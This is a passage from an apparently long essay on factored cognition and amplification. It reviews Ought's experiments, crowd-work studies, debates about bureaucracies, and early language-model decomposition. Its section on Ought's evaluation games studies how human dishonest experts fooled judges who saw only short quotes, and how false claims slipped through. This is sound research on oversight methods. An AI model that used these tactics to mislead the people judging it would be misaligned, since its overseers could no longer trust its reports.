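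That report supports part of the hypothesis, since it shows that self-contained pieces were useful when players had them. But players found it difficult to produce such pieces. Ought noticed that people needed several turns to learn that a group does better if each player makes a small contribution and makes it easy for the next player to continue, instead of getting as far as possible alone. Players gradually invented conventions, such as square brackets and strikethroughs to show newcomers which notes they could skip. Most people played only a few times, however, so they had little chance to become good at this.

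John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who uses Relay in a wider case against dividing up cognitive work, gives a bleaker account, which he heard from a participant. He says the shared document was mostly useless and progress did not accumulate, until eventually one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in five minutes. Wentworth was unsure about the five minutes, and the actual limit was ten. He also remembered hearing about the experiment in the summer of 2019, before it had taken place, but Relay had ended in November 2018. The organisers did find that documents became messy and hard to follow. But they recorded no lone solver, the players solved only four of the 40 problems, and the one success described in detail came from people who built on earlier work. A lone solver may still have been responsible for some of the other three.

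Rohin Shah, who is much more hopeful about trees than Wentworth, had foreseen most of the difficulties before anyone played. He predicted that a relay would need more than fifty times as long as he would to solve one hard problem, or over 250 hours of work by 1,500 people. He suspected they would never finish unless an expert happened to solve it in a single turn. A 45-minute problem seemed much more feasible to him. He thought the fifth player might ignore the first four, find the solution and explain it for others to implement, which is close to what Wentworth's informant described. Shah later added that he would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes per person, even about somewhat harder problems.

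Both a sceptic and a sympathiser expected Relay to go badly, so its result gives little reason to prefer one view to the other. Shah bases his hopes on conditions that Relay lacked, such as workers who are copies of one another and have had time to learn and refine a shared way of working. Relay also tested a chain instead of a tree. Every player received the original problem and could read everything earlier players had written, so only the time limit kept them from seeing all of it.

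### Ninety seconds per workspace

While Relay was running, Ought also tested the tree of workspaces itself with an app called Mosaic. The organisers had planned for a human manager to assign the workspaces, but this was harder than they expected, so they wrote a scheduler instead. It shared out the work evenly, kept two people from working on the same workspace, and made sure people resolved subquestions before the questions that depended on them.

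In late 2018, between seven and ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations met online for seven one-hour sessions. Together they spent about 50 person-hours, some of it discussing strategy. In all but one session they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. They generally had 90 seconds per workspace, except in the last session.

A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, roughly twelve times as long. If those hours are total working time, they amount to 40 to 80 workspaces of 90 seconds each. If they are hours on the clock with eight people taking part, the overhead was several times greater. Most questions couldn't be finished in one session, and the group solved only a few of those it attempted.

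Christiano's training scheme requires several workers to do better than one worker under the same limits. It doesn't require a tree to be as quick as a person who can read the whole passage, so a tree can meet the requirement even though this is an impractical way to pass exams. Someone who needs five minutes for a question will often fail at it in 90 seconds, so a tree that answers it after 60 workspaces has done more than one of its members could under that limit. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more time per question and a bit more practice, which would satisfy Christiano's requirement for one narrow kind of task. However, the sessions were too short to confirm this, and the participants had already needed several rounds of practice on this kind of question to get that far.

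Ought said only, with hesitation, that factored cognition itself seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." It thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. SAT passages are short, in plain English, and understandable without learning a new concept, so these questions provide little evidence about the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

The sessions influenced the design of later experiments. A limit of 90 seconds made people frantic, which may have made the task unnecessarily hard. Ought came to prefer limiting bandwidth, for example by capping each workspace's input and output at 400 characters. Workers could then think for as long as they liked about the little they saw. Participants also lacked shared norms. For instance, they didn't know whether to use up their time budget when more time wasn't helping or to hand back the rest.

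To save time, the organisers introduced oracles, participants with unlimited budgets and full background information. An oracle directly answers the subquestions that people could obviously answer by splitting them further, which leaves the doubtful ones to ordinary workers. This makes a large tree practical but weakens the test. An oracle who has read the whole passage knows which details matter and may include them in an answer, so workers higher in the tree receive context that might have been lost without oracles.

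### One honest expert and one dishonest one

Once oracles answer most of the subquestions, someone has to decide which parts of the tree are worth working through. Ought considered letting adversaries choose, who would win by finding a place where decomposition fails. It realised that this experiment would already be close to factored evaluation, which was one reason it switched in March 2019 from building answers to judging answers that experts supplied.

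Stuhlmüller demonstrated the new method in a talk that June. In his example, two experts have read an article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The judge has never heard of the plan and must decide which expert is right about whether it could have worked.

```
Could Project Habakkuk have worked?
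    A: No, the approach had fundamental problems.
    B: Yes, if military commanders had not opposed it.
└── What is the best argument for B?
        A television programme built a boat from pykrete.
    └── How strong is that argument?
        └── Did the makers doubt it would work at scale?
                Quote 1: they found pykrete to be bulletproof
                Quote 2: they built a small boat but doubted
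                         that a carrier was possible
```

The person at the bottom only has to see that the second quote answers the question and the first doesn't. From this choice, the person above learns that the makers had doubts, which weakens the argument for B and so favours A. No judge needs to know anything about ships, but the method works only if somebody asks the questions that lead to a decisive quote.

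The main series of experiments used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The judge had to say what the reviewer thought of the album but could read at most 650 characters, a little over a hundred words. One expert was honest, while the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible answer that anyone who had read the whole review would recognise as wrong. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question also produced two competing answers, and a different judge chose between them under the same rules. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where a quote came from. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that only the dishonest expert had a real incentive, since Ought relied on the honest one to do the right thing.

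By October 2019, more than 60 people were working a combined 150-plus hours a week on these experiments, about three times as much work each week as the whole of Relay. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and it did not report how often judges chose the honest answer.

One reason was that many trees were too large to finish. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments over more than two months. They asked 42 subquestions and still had no answer to the root question. The rules made trees this large almost inevitable. If the first judge asks six questions and the judge of each of these asks six more, a tree only two levels deep already contains 42 questions.

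Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and each accepts the other's answers everywhere else. Debate uses the same shortcut, which makes it much smaller than a full tree. The shortcut also shifts some of the responsibility from the judges to the honest expert, who has to recognise where the opponent's case is weakest. If the honest expert concedes the wrong branch, even careful judges cannot correct the mistake.

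Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people tried to win, as they do in other games. Players found useful tactics, but many suited only the particular rules and Pitchfork reviews. Four more general ideas came from participants, staff and Christiano. In one, the judge splits each answer into separate claims and asks for evidence for each. In another, the judge asks both experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it might mislead. Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure to use for the decision, then following it. This is a form of meta-reasoning, made harder because one of the experts is lying. Saunders also proposed having the experts write out a complete argument in advance, so that judges would only need to check it.

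None of these ideas seemed sufficient on its own, and Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to work on strategy for a sustained period. This is awkward for the hypothesis, under which workers should be able to find good decompositions through short pieces of work. Some sixty people worked on the problem now and then and mostly failed to find them. However, they did not have a large tree to help them look, and they were playing a game against each other instead of working together on a method.

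Even skilled participants also made avoidable mistakes at times, such as misreading a question or a quote, and a single mistake could let a dishonest expert win. Ought began giving the same job to several people and taking a vote. It also decided to develop strategies itself and test them first on very small trees.

Even a reliable result would have applied only to a small gap in knowledge between the judge and the experts, since the judge could have read the album review in a few minutes. Ought used this gap because it was easy to create. It planned to widen the gap until the experts knew a whole book or had years of specialist training, but never reached that stage.

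### Arguments about film reviews

The last experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, replaced the game with finished arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert or, in some cases, another critic on his site, and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. One claim was that the film took a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then wrote subclaims to support the main claim and picked quotes to support each subclaim. A second expert added quotes that counted against each step.

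Judges never saw the whole review or the whole argument, whereas in most versions of debate the judge can look at the entire exchange before deciding. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and rated, from 0% to 100%, how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and rated how likely it was. Ought also tested two simpler versions of every tree. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they saw the claim with quotes but no subclaims.

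At least four people rated each step. A step passed if a chosen percentile of their ratings exceeded a chosen threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the median is 25% and the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so a lower percentile gives more influence to the sceptics. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

Ought built 51 trees and collected 2,722 judgements, enough to analyse 49 of the trees at every depth. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. Because Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, it looked for the settings at each depth that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

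| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | none | quotes | subclaims and quotes |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts cover all 51 trees at the first two depths and 49 at depth 2. Someone who called every claim false would score 0.51 without reading anything, so the improvement at depth 2 comes from accepting eleven claims, ten of them true. A person who picked eleven of the 49 claims at random would do that well less than once in 500 tries. But that figure greatly overstates the evidence, because Ought chose the settings from thousands of combinations after seeing the data. The same search at depth 0, where judges had nothing to base a judgment on, found a setting that scored 0.55.

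The best settings at depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. The 1st percentile is almost the lowest rating, so a single rating well below 23%, out of about 32 in an average tree, could be enough to reject the claim. Accuracy was 0.59 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, and 0.55 with the median and a threshold of 75%.

A veto worked better than an average because the judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. Their mean rating was above 50% on most steps, even for false claims that the experts had made up. Voting can't remove an error that most voters share, so the fitted rule relied on the few suspicious judges. Another comparison depends less on the choice of threshold. Ought took the 25th percentile of the ratings for each step, and it was below 25% for at least one step in nine of the trees with false claims, but in only one of the trees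 with true claims. So the judges detected some bad arguments, though most of the false claims had no step rated that low.

The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 matters most for the hypothesis, because it shows whether splitting the judgement further helps. The difference was one more true claim accepted and one fewer false one, which is far too small to mean anything. The reading limit also differed, at 600 characters for judges at the top of a depth-2 tree and 400 for those at depth 1.

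### How a false claim got through

One of the false claims was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two quotes from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotes will probably accept the claim, since "brats" and "kids" who are angry at their parents sound like teenagers. The reviewer was mocking immature adults in their twenties. Anyone who reads the whole review can work this out from scattered remarks, such as a mention that one member of the group has graduated from college.

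Ought described the general pattern in terms of probabilities. If S is the false claim, q a short quote and t the full text of the review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The odds on the claim go from at least 3 to 2 in favour to at least 9 to 1 against, so the rest of the review contains evidence against the claim with a strength of more than 13 to 1. The second expert had read the whole review but could pass on only 200 characters of quotes, while the relevant remarks might be spread over 5,000 characters. No short quote had the same effect as the full review, so the correction never reached the judge.

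The loss was partly due to the rules, which required rebuttals to be quotes. Otherwise, the second expert could have written "These are adults, and one has finished college" in far fewer than 200 characters. Ought proposed allowing claims as rebuttals, with their own supporting quotes and counter-quotes. That would probably have fixed this case, but it would have made the tree larger. The experiment therefore shows how context can disappear between two workers, but not that 200 characters are too few to convey it.

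Another false claim rested on subclaims that could all be true without proving it. The expert claimed that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were about the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism, the controversy over it, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics. Judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quote can show that something is missing.

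Ought examined the errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, where the judges' combined ratings accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges didn't notice that key evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also involved steps that were still complicated, which defeats the purpose of splitting the work.

The evidence for six of the twelve wrongly rejected claims was ambiguous or indirect. One review spends a paragraph on the small cruelties that a decent woman puts up with, such as a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of the book she is reading. A reader can tell from the whole paragraph that the critic likes the film, but not from any single sentence, just as the editor notices a change of tone by reading across a manuscript. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases but did not test any.

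On review, it was unclear whether the expert had correctly labelled three of the false claims and five of the true ones, so up to eight of the judges' 21 errors may be partly due to wrong labels.

### What the designs left open

The film-review study came closest to a controlled test, but Ought listed serious weaknesses in it. Ought's employees wrote the claims knowing the purpose of the experiment, and chose claims that suited trees of depth 2. Ought did not register its analysis in advance, and it adjusted the instructions while collecting data. Many participants also judged several steps of the same tree, which could give them context they weren't supposed to have. Ought asked them to report this and excluded the ratings of those who did, but people may not notice when something they read earlier affects their judgement.

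The study also had no judges who saw a complete tree at once. Comparing such judges with the separate ones would have shown how many mistakes came from splitting the argument and how many from trees that contained too little evidence for anyone. The study did compare its judges with full readers, because the experts who supplied the correct answers had read the review. But that comparison combines the loss from reducing a review to a few quotes with the loss from dividing those quotes among judges.

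In June 2019, Stuhlmüller hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence", at least on limited sets of questions, within a year or so. He said it had taken about six months of trial and error to arrive at the evaluation game. Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of that year and went on to build a research assistant based on language models.

Ought's staff explained why the earlier work had been hard to interpret in a 2022 *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an online forum. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether decomposition had failed or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings "seemed brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task". They had considered essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasts as tasks, and choosing among them had felt about as hard as designing the method they wanted to test.

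## What crowd work, firms and markets show

People were dividing work among strangers long before Ought's experiments. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, people label images or transcribe recordings in tasks that take from a few seconds to a few minutes. In February 2010, Aniket Kittur, a human-computer interaction researcher, and his colleagues looked at 13,449 groups of these tasks and found that the most common payment was three cents. Nearly all the tasks were self-contained. In 2011 the team published CrowdForge, a system that lets Mechanical Turk workers produce things whose parts depend on one another.

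### Articles written by strangers

CrowdForge uses three kinds of task. In a partition task, a worker splits the job into parts. In a map task, other workers do the same step on each part, and in a reduce task someone merges their results. To produce an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline. For each heading, several others each supplied one fact and its source, and another worker turned those facts into a paragraph. Software then joined the paragraphs.

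The team made five articles this way, using an average of 36 tasks and $3.26 for each. They also paid eight people $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen new workers rated every article on its facts, language and structure, and on how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01 out of 5 and varied less in quality than the individual ones, which averaged 3.75. The Simple English Wikipedia article on New York scored 3.95.

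Christiano's scheme needs groups that do better than one of their members, and here a group did. But with only 13 articles, the difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The lone writers' articles were also 40% shorter, and they may have stopped early because three dollars is poor pay for researching and writing an article. If so, the comparison partly measures how much work people will do for three dollars, while the hypothesis is about what they can do in a short time.

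The same doubt applies to a second test, in which workers made a table comparing cars for a suburban family. One worker listed criteria such as safety, another listed cars, and others found facts for each cell and condensed them into a sentence. The table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70. The team could not get anyone to make such a table alone, even for more money.

One bad outline spoiled one of the New York articles, because every later step depended on it. To find a remedy, the team collected 20 outlines for an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and asked other workers to combine three at a time into a new one. Raters comparing a merged outline with an original preferred the merged one 61% of the time, and three merged outlines did better than the best original. Merging could therefore replace majority voting when no two workers will write the same answer. The team did not test merging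 against a vote among the same three outlines, which would also have removed some of the bad ones.

The hardest test was to turn a research paper from *Science*, about how social influence makes songs popular, into a news story. The team designed the process with two professional journalists. It had 31 kinds of subtask, used 262 contributions from workers and cost about $100. Workers who received the whole paper and had to name its most important point found the job too big. They did much better with the abstract and a good opening paragraph written for a different paper. A small panel that included a journalist and the paper's first author rated the openings from 1.25 to 6.25 out of 7, and descriptions of the research from 1.8 to 4.4. Seven of the first ten openings contained the main point. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned another important finding, that it was very hard to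 predict which songs would become popular, although the paper's author said many real reporters had missed it too.

The journalism test shows how much a crowd can do once someone has arranged the work well. But the workers did little of the decomposing themselves. Researchers and journalists who had read the paper chose the arrangement after trying several, and scientists who understood the whole paper wrote its abstract. CrowdForge also had no recursion, so a worker who found a piece too large could not split it again, as a worker in Ought's tree can.

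### Who keeps the overview

Collaborative projects usually rely on a few people who know how the parts fit together. Kittur and colleagues found that extra editors on Wikipedia help with work that needs little coordination but can harm work that needs a lot. Articles with many editors did better when a few of them did most of the work.

Nathan Hahn, Kittur and colleagues tried to do without such people in the Knowledge Accelerator, a 2016 system. Workers found web pages relevant to a question, such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, then clipped useful passages, sorted the clips by topic and turned each topic into a section of an article, while only the software had all the pieces. Raters thought the articles compared well with the top web pages on the same questions, and the articles matched or came close to some carefully edited sources. According to Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented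 Cognition*, Kittur hoped eventually to capture a fraction of what everyone learns each day and pass it on to later learners.

This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the New York articles, because the workers had to relate their pieces to other people's. However, people had already answered the questions online, and the parts of a good answer hardly affect one another. Advice about plungers stays correct whatever another worker writes about drain cleaner. In a transit plan, by contrast, a new bus lane changes the demand for trains.

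*No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein, 2018) examined more interdependent work. It studied 22 crowd workers in six teams, each with a web development project and a workflow that laid out the steps in advance. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but often kept workers from changing the plan when they learned something new. For example, a programmer might discover that the agreed design doesn't work on a phone and need the designer to reconsider it, when the workflow has already moved past the design stage. The paper argues that all sufficiently complex goals need this kind of open-ended adaptation, so complex work may be a fundamental limit for fixed workflows.

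Ought's tree partly avoids this limit because its workers write subquestions as they go. A worker who gets a surprising answer can try a different approach. But the programmer and the designer in the example are in different branches, so the news has to reach someone responsible for both, and that person has to recognise its importance from a short answer.

Real organisations solve this by letting people talk to one another and by changing who does what. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, in *Flash Organizations*, gave crowds roles, teams and a hierarchy that members could rearrange during the work. These groups developed products, software and a game, which earlier crowd workflows had not managed. They show that strangers from the internet can do complex work, but they are weak evidence that the tree would work, since the members stayed with the project and knew what it was for.

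Even simple designs involve a trade-off in how much to show each worker. When CrowdForge's workers could not see one another's facts, they could submit the same one. Showing them the facts would have added reading and might have led them to copy the first idea. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023), a review of 107 papers on crowd work and on chains of language model calls, found that designers get varied answers both by giving several workers the same task and by letting workers communicate. The choice depends on what the designer wants from the whole, so somebody with an overview has to make this decision too.

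### Better wheels without better explanations

Workers can sometimes make progress on a problem that none of them understands. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave people a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. People worked in chains of five. Each person had five tries, then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person. The wheels became faster along the chain, but the last people in a chain were no better than the first at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

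In some chains, people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but the theories did not help. A wheel's speed depends both on how far the weights are from the centre and on how they balance, and most people's theories covered only one of these. Successors who received one of these partial theories seem to have experimented less widely.

It is encouraging for a tree that improvements can accumulate through very short messages. The theories are a reason for caution, because much of what a worker writes for others is explanation, and a partial explanation can be worse than a bare record of what worked. The task also made improvement unusually easy, because everyone could see the entire wheel and learned its speed after every try, so they could tell whether a change had helped without needing a theory.

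### Wentworth's case from ordinary companies

John Wentworth, who also criticised Ought's relay experiment, argued in 2022 that no special experiment was necessary, because anyone who has done office work at a company with more than a dozen people knows that people are bad at factoring problems. HCH looks to him like an infinite bureaucracy. He says that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, just as HCH's defenders say the members of the tree would be. He thinks bureaucracies are incompetent largely because few people can coordinate others and good ways of connecting one person's work to another's are scarce. He wrote this as a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were kinder.

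Wentworth's main example is a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner has a rough idea of what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, while the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expected that an owner with legal training would usually write a much better contract than the pair. He had seen the same thing in software, where a product designer who could also program did far better than a designer working with an engineer. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries without finding a general solution. He therefore expected little from Cotra's proposed experiments, in which people without expertise try to get expert-level work out of a model that knows more than they do.

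The contract example shows that dividing knowledge between two people can make the result worse. But amplification only requires that a person with help does better than the same person without it, and an owner with a lawyer will usually get a better contract than an owner alone. Wentworth's comparison matters more for the competitive version of the hypothesis, where the tree could be competing with a single AI system that, like his legally trained owner, has learned both the law and the business.

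He accepts that some work factors well. Production lines divide manufacturing successfully, and so do competitive markets in interchangeable products. A carmaker can buy bolts knowing only their size, strength and price, and the bolt maker needn't know anything about cars. But he argues that people cannot factor problems in general, and that a plan to solve alignment through a tree has to factor a great many. If people cannot split even one of them without missing something crucial, the whole plan can fail. Suppose a plan depends on 100 subproblems, and there is a 99% chance, independently for each, that people can split it. The chance that they can split all of them is about 37%.

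A project may be able to avoid a hard subproblem by taking a different approach. A firm can also give the subproblem to one capable person for six months, which the tree can't do because everyone in it has only fifteen minutes.

One commenter thought Wentworth had the facts about companies backwards, arguing that groups clearly achieve things individuals can't, partly because different people work on different parts. The commenter said that the sale value of start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator rises roughly in line with their number of employees, and that almost all those sold for over $100 million have more than 100. Wentworth replied that the causation runs mostly from success to hiring, and recalled that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He added that a hundred people naturally get more done in a month than one. A test of factoring would have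 to check whether they still do when no individual does a large part of the work.

Another commenter's rough impression, mostly from programming projects with up to a hundred people, was that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. By that rule, a hundred people are only ten times as fast as one, and ten people are more than three times as fast. Christiano and colleagues would be satisfied if ten copies did just ten per cent better than one. However, the people on those teams spent months on a project, so the rule may not hold for workers with fifteen minutes.

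Companies are also a biased sample. The first commenter wondered whether large companies almost by definition work on problems that can be factored, because otherwise they would have no reason to hire so many people. If so, their success shows little about problems that nobody has managed to build a large company around.

### Leaky abstractions

Steven Byrnes, who compared factored cognition to a meeting where people leave too early, also drew on his years in engineering teams. He agrees that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could. But in his experience, they have to keep explaining things to one another until their understandings overlap heavily, because all abstractions leak. An abstraction is a simple description that lets others use a part without knowing its details, such as "a laser with this power and wavelength". It leaks when an omitted detail matters elsewhere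 in the device, for example if the laser's power drifts as it warms up.

At his last job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, read specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what users needed, all on the same project. He was not the best person for each task. But the best solution to a problem with the laser was sometimes a different algorithm, and a problem with a chip might disappear once someone realised that the users needed something slightly different. One person had to know about both parts to notice this. He concluded that replacing the project's ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would make it collapse.

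If ten engineers have 100 hours each and everyone needs an hour with every colleague, each spends nine hours talking and has 91 left for the design. A hundred engineers with ten hours each would each need 99 hours for the conversations alone.

A tree avoids this arithmetic because each worker deals only with the person who asked the question and the people who answer the subquestions. The laser expert and the algorithm expert therefore never talk. If the solution depends on a connection between their parts, someone above them has to think to ask about it, or one of them has to mention a detail without knowing that it matters.

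Byrnes's evidence is his own experience in one kind of engineering, and he acknowledged that even keen supporters of factored cognition claim only that it might work and is worth trying. Still, his experience fits well with the crowd studies, in which strangers succeeded when the parts of a task hardly affected one another and struggled when a discovery in one part should have changed another.

### Conflicting interests or missing information

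Wei Dai objected that Wentworth was relying on the behaviour of people with different interests. In economic theory, conflicting interests cause most organisational waste. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the usual costs of doing business with others would vanish, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist when everyone could sell their work on an open market. Real workers are also expensive, so organisations must limit how many people they employ to coordinate, while a tree can include any number of them. Dai was quite sceptical of HCH himself, but he thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would still not be enough.

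Wentworth replied that a major limit on organisations is credit assignment, working out which contributions made a result good or bad. If a transit plan fails, the fault may lie in the demand forecast, the cost estimate or the way someone combined them, and honest people can find it as hard to tell which as dishonest people do. Wentworth thinks prices, which economists usually treat as incentives, also carry information that people would need even if they agreed on everything. Dai answered that people in real institutions have a reason to distort credit in their own favour, and asked how experience with those institutions could show that the problem would remain without that incentive. Wentworth pointed to the start-ups of about twenty people where he had worked. At most of them, people broadly shared a goal and weren't trying to claim undue credit, yet they still had plenty of coordination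 problems.

Another participant in the discussion supported Wentworth with an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Then they agreed that each of them could do as they liked if they estimated the risk in microcovids (one-in-a-million chances of infection) and paid the house a dollar for each one. They had estimated that an infection would cost everyone about a million dollars in total, which works out to a dollar per microcovid. After that, they negotiated much less. They had been arguing because they had no quick way to learn what one person's walk cost the others, not because anyone was cheating, since they trusted one another completely about their exposure.

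The example shows that people with closely aligned goals still need information about costs and benefits elsewhere, and that a single number can sometimes convey it. Dai accepted this, but thought that slow and costly communication matters less where labour is free, and that conflicting interests cause a different kind of problem by leading people to misstate the price.

The budgets in Ought's trees are a crude price system. A worker decides how much budget to give each subquestion, but can't see whether another branch would make better use of it. Participants in the Mosaic sessions had this problem when they didn't know whether to spend their remaining time or return it. They all shared a goal, as Wentworth's argument requires.

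He also doubts that shared goals remove bias. People tend to unintentionally leave out evidence against their own answers, and copies of a person would do the same. This could help persuasive errors spread up the tree.

### Copies instead of colleagues

Rohin Shah accepted much of what Wentworth said about bureaucracies but thought a tree of AI systems would differ from them. He hoped the base model would be trying to do the task, without the other desires that people bring to work. There would be less politics, since every worker would be the same model. Developers could work out an elaborate way of collaborating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach it to each new employee. The tree would also be large enough to try strategies that no human organisation could. Finally, outsiders impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore, and Shah didn't expect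 this to happen to a tree.

Wentworth found the argument about a reusable method of working convincing. He said that if so much depends on such a method, alignment researchers should prioritize testing methods of this kind with people, as Ought had partly done. He rejected the argument from size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and anyone who expects this to reverse at an enormous scale needs a reason. Shah agreed that scale helps only if each larger group does at least slightly better than the one before. He was optimistic that this would happen, partly because small real teams often do better than individuals.

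Both men also imagined a group made up of copies of themselves. Shah thought the copies would do far better than he would alone, provided they had time to develop their methods. Wentworth thought a small team of his copies would beat one of him, but that they would refuse to form a bureaucracy. He expected them to work in small teams in the same room and use forums, contractors and rewards for solved problems. He distrusted even this prediction, since most people probably imagine that an organisation of people like themselves would avoid the usual failures.

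| Feature | Ordinary organisations | A tree of copies |
|---|---|---|
| Rival careers and departments | Common | Mostly absent |
| Extra people to coordinate the work | Expensive | Cheap, if distillation works |
| A shared way of working | Each newcomer has to learn it | One model learns it and every copy has it |
| Learning that a detail matters elsewhere | Conversation and overlapping knowledge | Only through written questions and answers |
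| Finding the cause of a bad result | Hard, with many records missing | Hard, but with a full written record |
| Months of one person's attention | Available for hard problems | Not available |

William Saunders had earlier warned against picturing HCH as a set of Mechanical Turk workers who each see a question, think briefly and write some subquestions, guided only by good sense. He preferred to imagine that a research team spends a long time studying how to split questions, tests its ideas on people like the workers and writes a manual, which each worker studies carefully before starting. He compared this to translation, where nobody could list the German for every possible ten-word English sentence, but a trained person can translate any of them. Saunders was mainly concerned with safety, but preparation should also make the workers more capable. CrowdForge's workers improved after seeing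 a single good example.

A reader objected that such a manual puts the work back on the researchers, who would have to foresee every important problem of reasoning before the system runs. Saunders partly agreed. Bob can still do some things that fixed rules would not, such as understanding a question with a typo, though the less he sees, the fewer mistakes he can notice. The people writing the manual would also have plenty of time and a view of the whole task, like the researchers and journalists who designed CrowdForge's news story. For the tree to go beyond what those people know, its workers would have to improve the manual themselves, in short pieces of work. The crowd workers never had to do this, because the researchers redesigned the process themselves.

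## What trees and teams of language models have done

Language models can take the place of human workers, and they cost so little that researchers can use thousands at once. Every copy can also follow the same manual, as Shah hoped. But a model starts each piece of work with different knowledge from a person with ten minutes, because its training covered calculus, group theory and several languages. A model given a page from the middle of a textbook doesn't need to be told what a group is. So if a tree of models succeeds, that is evidence that well-educated workers can manage with little context, but not that a tree can use ideas none of its workers have learned, which was what Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

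Models can also read far more at once than people can. They process text in tokens, short chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word, and a model's context window is the most text it can take in at one time. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) gives the window of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 272,000 tokens, or about 200,000 words, which would take a person more than thirteen hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most experiments with models don't limit reading any further, so they test a version of the hypothesis with very high bandwidth.

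### Early trees

In the first tests, the models did little of the decomposition themselves. In the algorithmic tasks of 2018, a short program chose the subquestions. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People could therefore judge each small step without having read the novel. A few of the final summaries were as good as ones people had written, but many read like lists of events. The procedure was the same for every book, and the model had to summarise chapter three without information about which details would matter in chapter thirty.

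Ought returned to decomposition in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), using chains of model calls to answer questions about scientific papers. When a chain gave a wrong answer, Ought's staff read its steps, found the one that had failed, and divided or rewrote it. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. Ought had hoped that readable steps would allow this kind of repair. But the staff could see the whole chain, so they had the same overview as the researchers who designed CrowdForge's news story.

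### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab tested how long a chain of tiny steps can get. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that wrote out all the moves themselves usually managed five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

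Meyerson's team gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy, and returned one move and the new positions. A worker needs no other information because a standard rule for an even number of disks alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The worker can tell from the previous move which kind comes next, and can ignore the thousands of moves before it.

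At least three model calls voted on each move, and the first answer to lead by three votes won. The software discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both were signs of confusion. About one in ten replies over 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones. Discarding badly formatted replies also reduced the errors that voters shared. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but all 1,048,575 moves were right.

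This is strong evidence that errors need not ruin a very long chain, but almost no evidence that a tree can find its own way of splitting a problem, because people decided what counted as a step and put the strategy into every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues did this to separate what they call execution from insight. They chose the strategy that models most often propose when they aren't given one, so a model could have supplied this insight too. But the puzzle is old, its solutions are well known, and a few lines of code can solve it.

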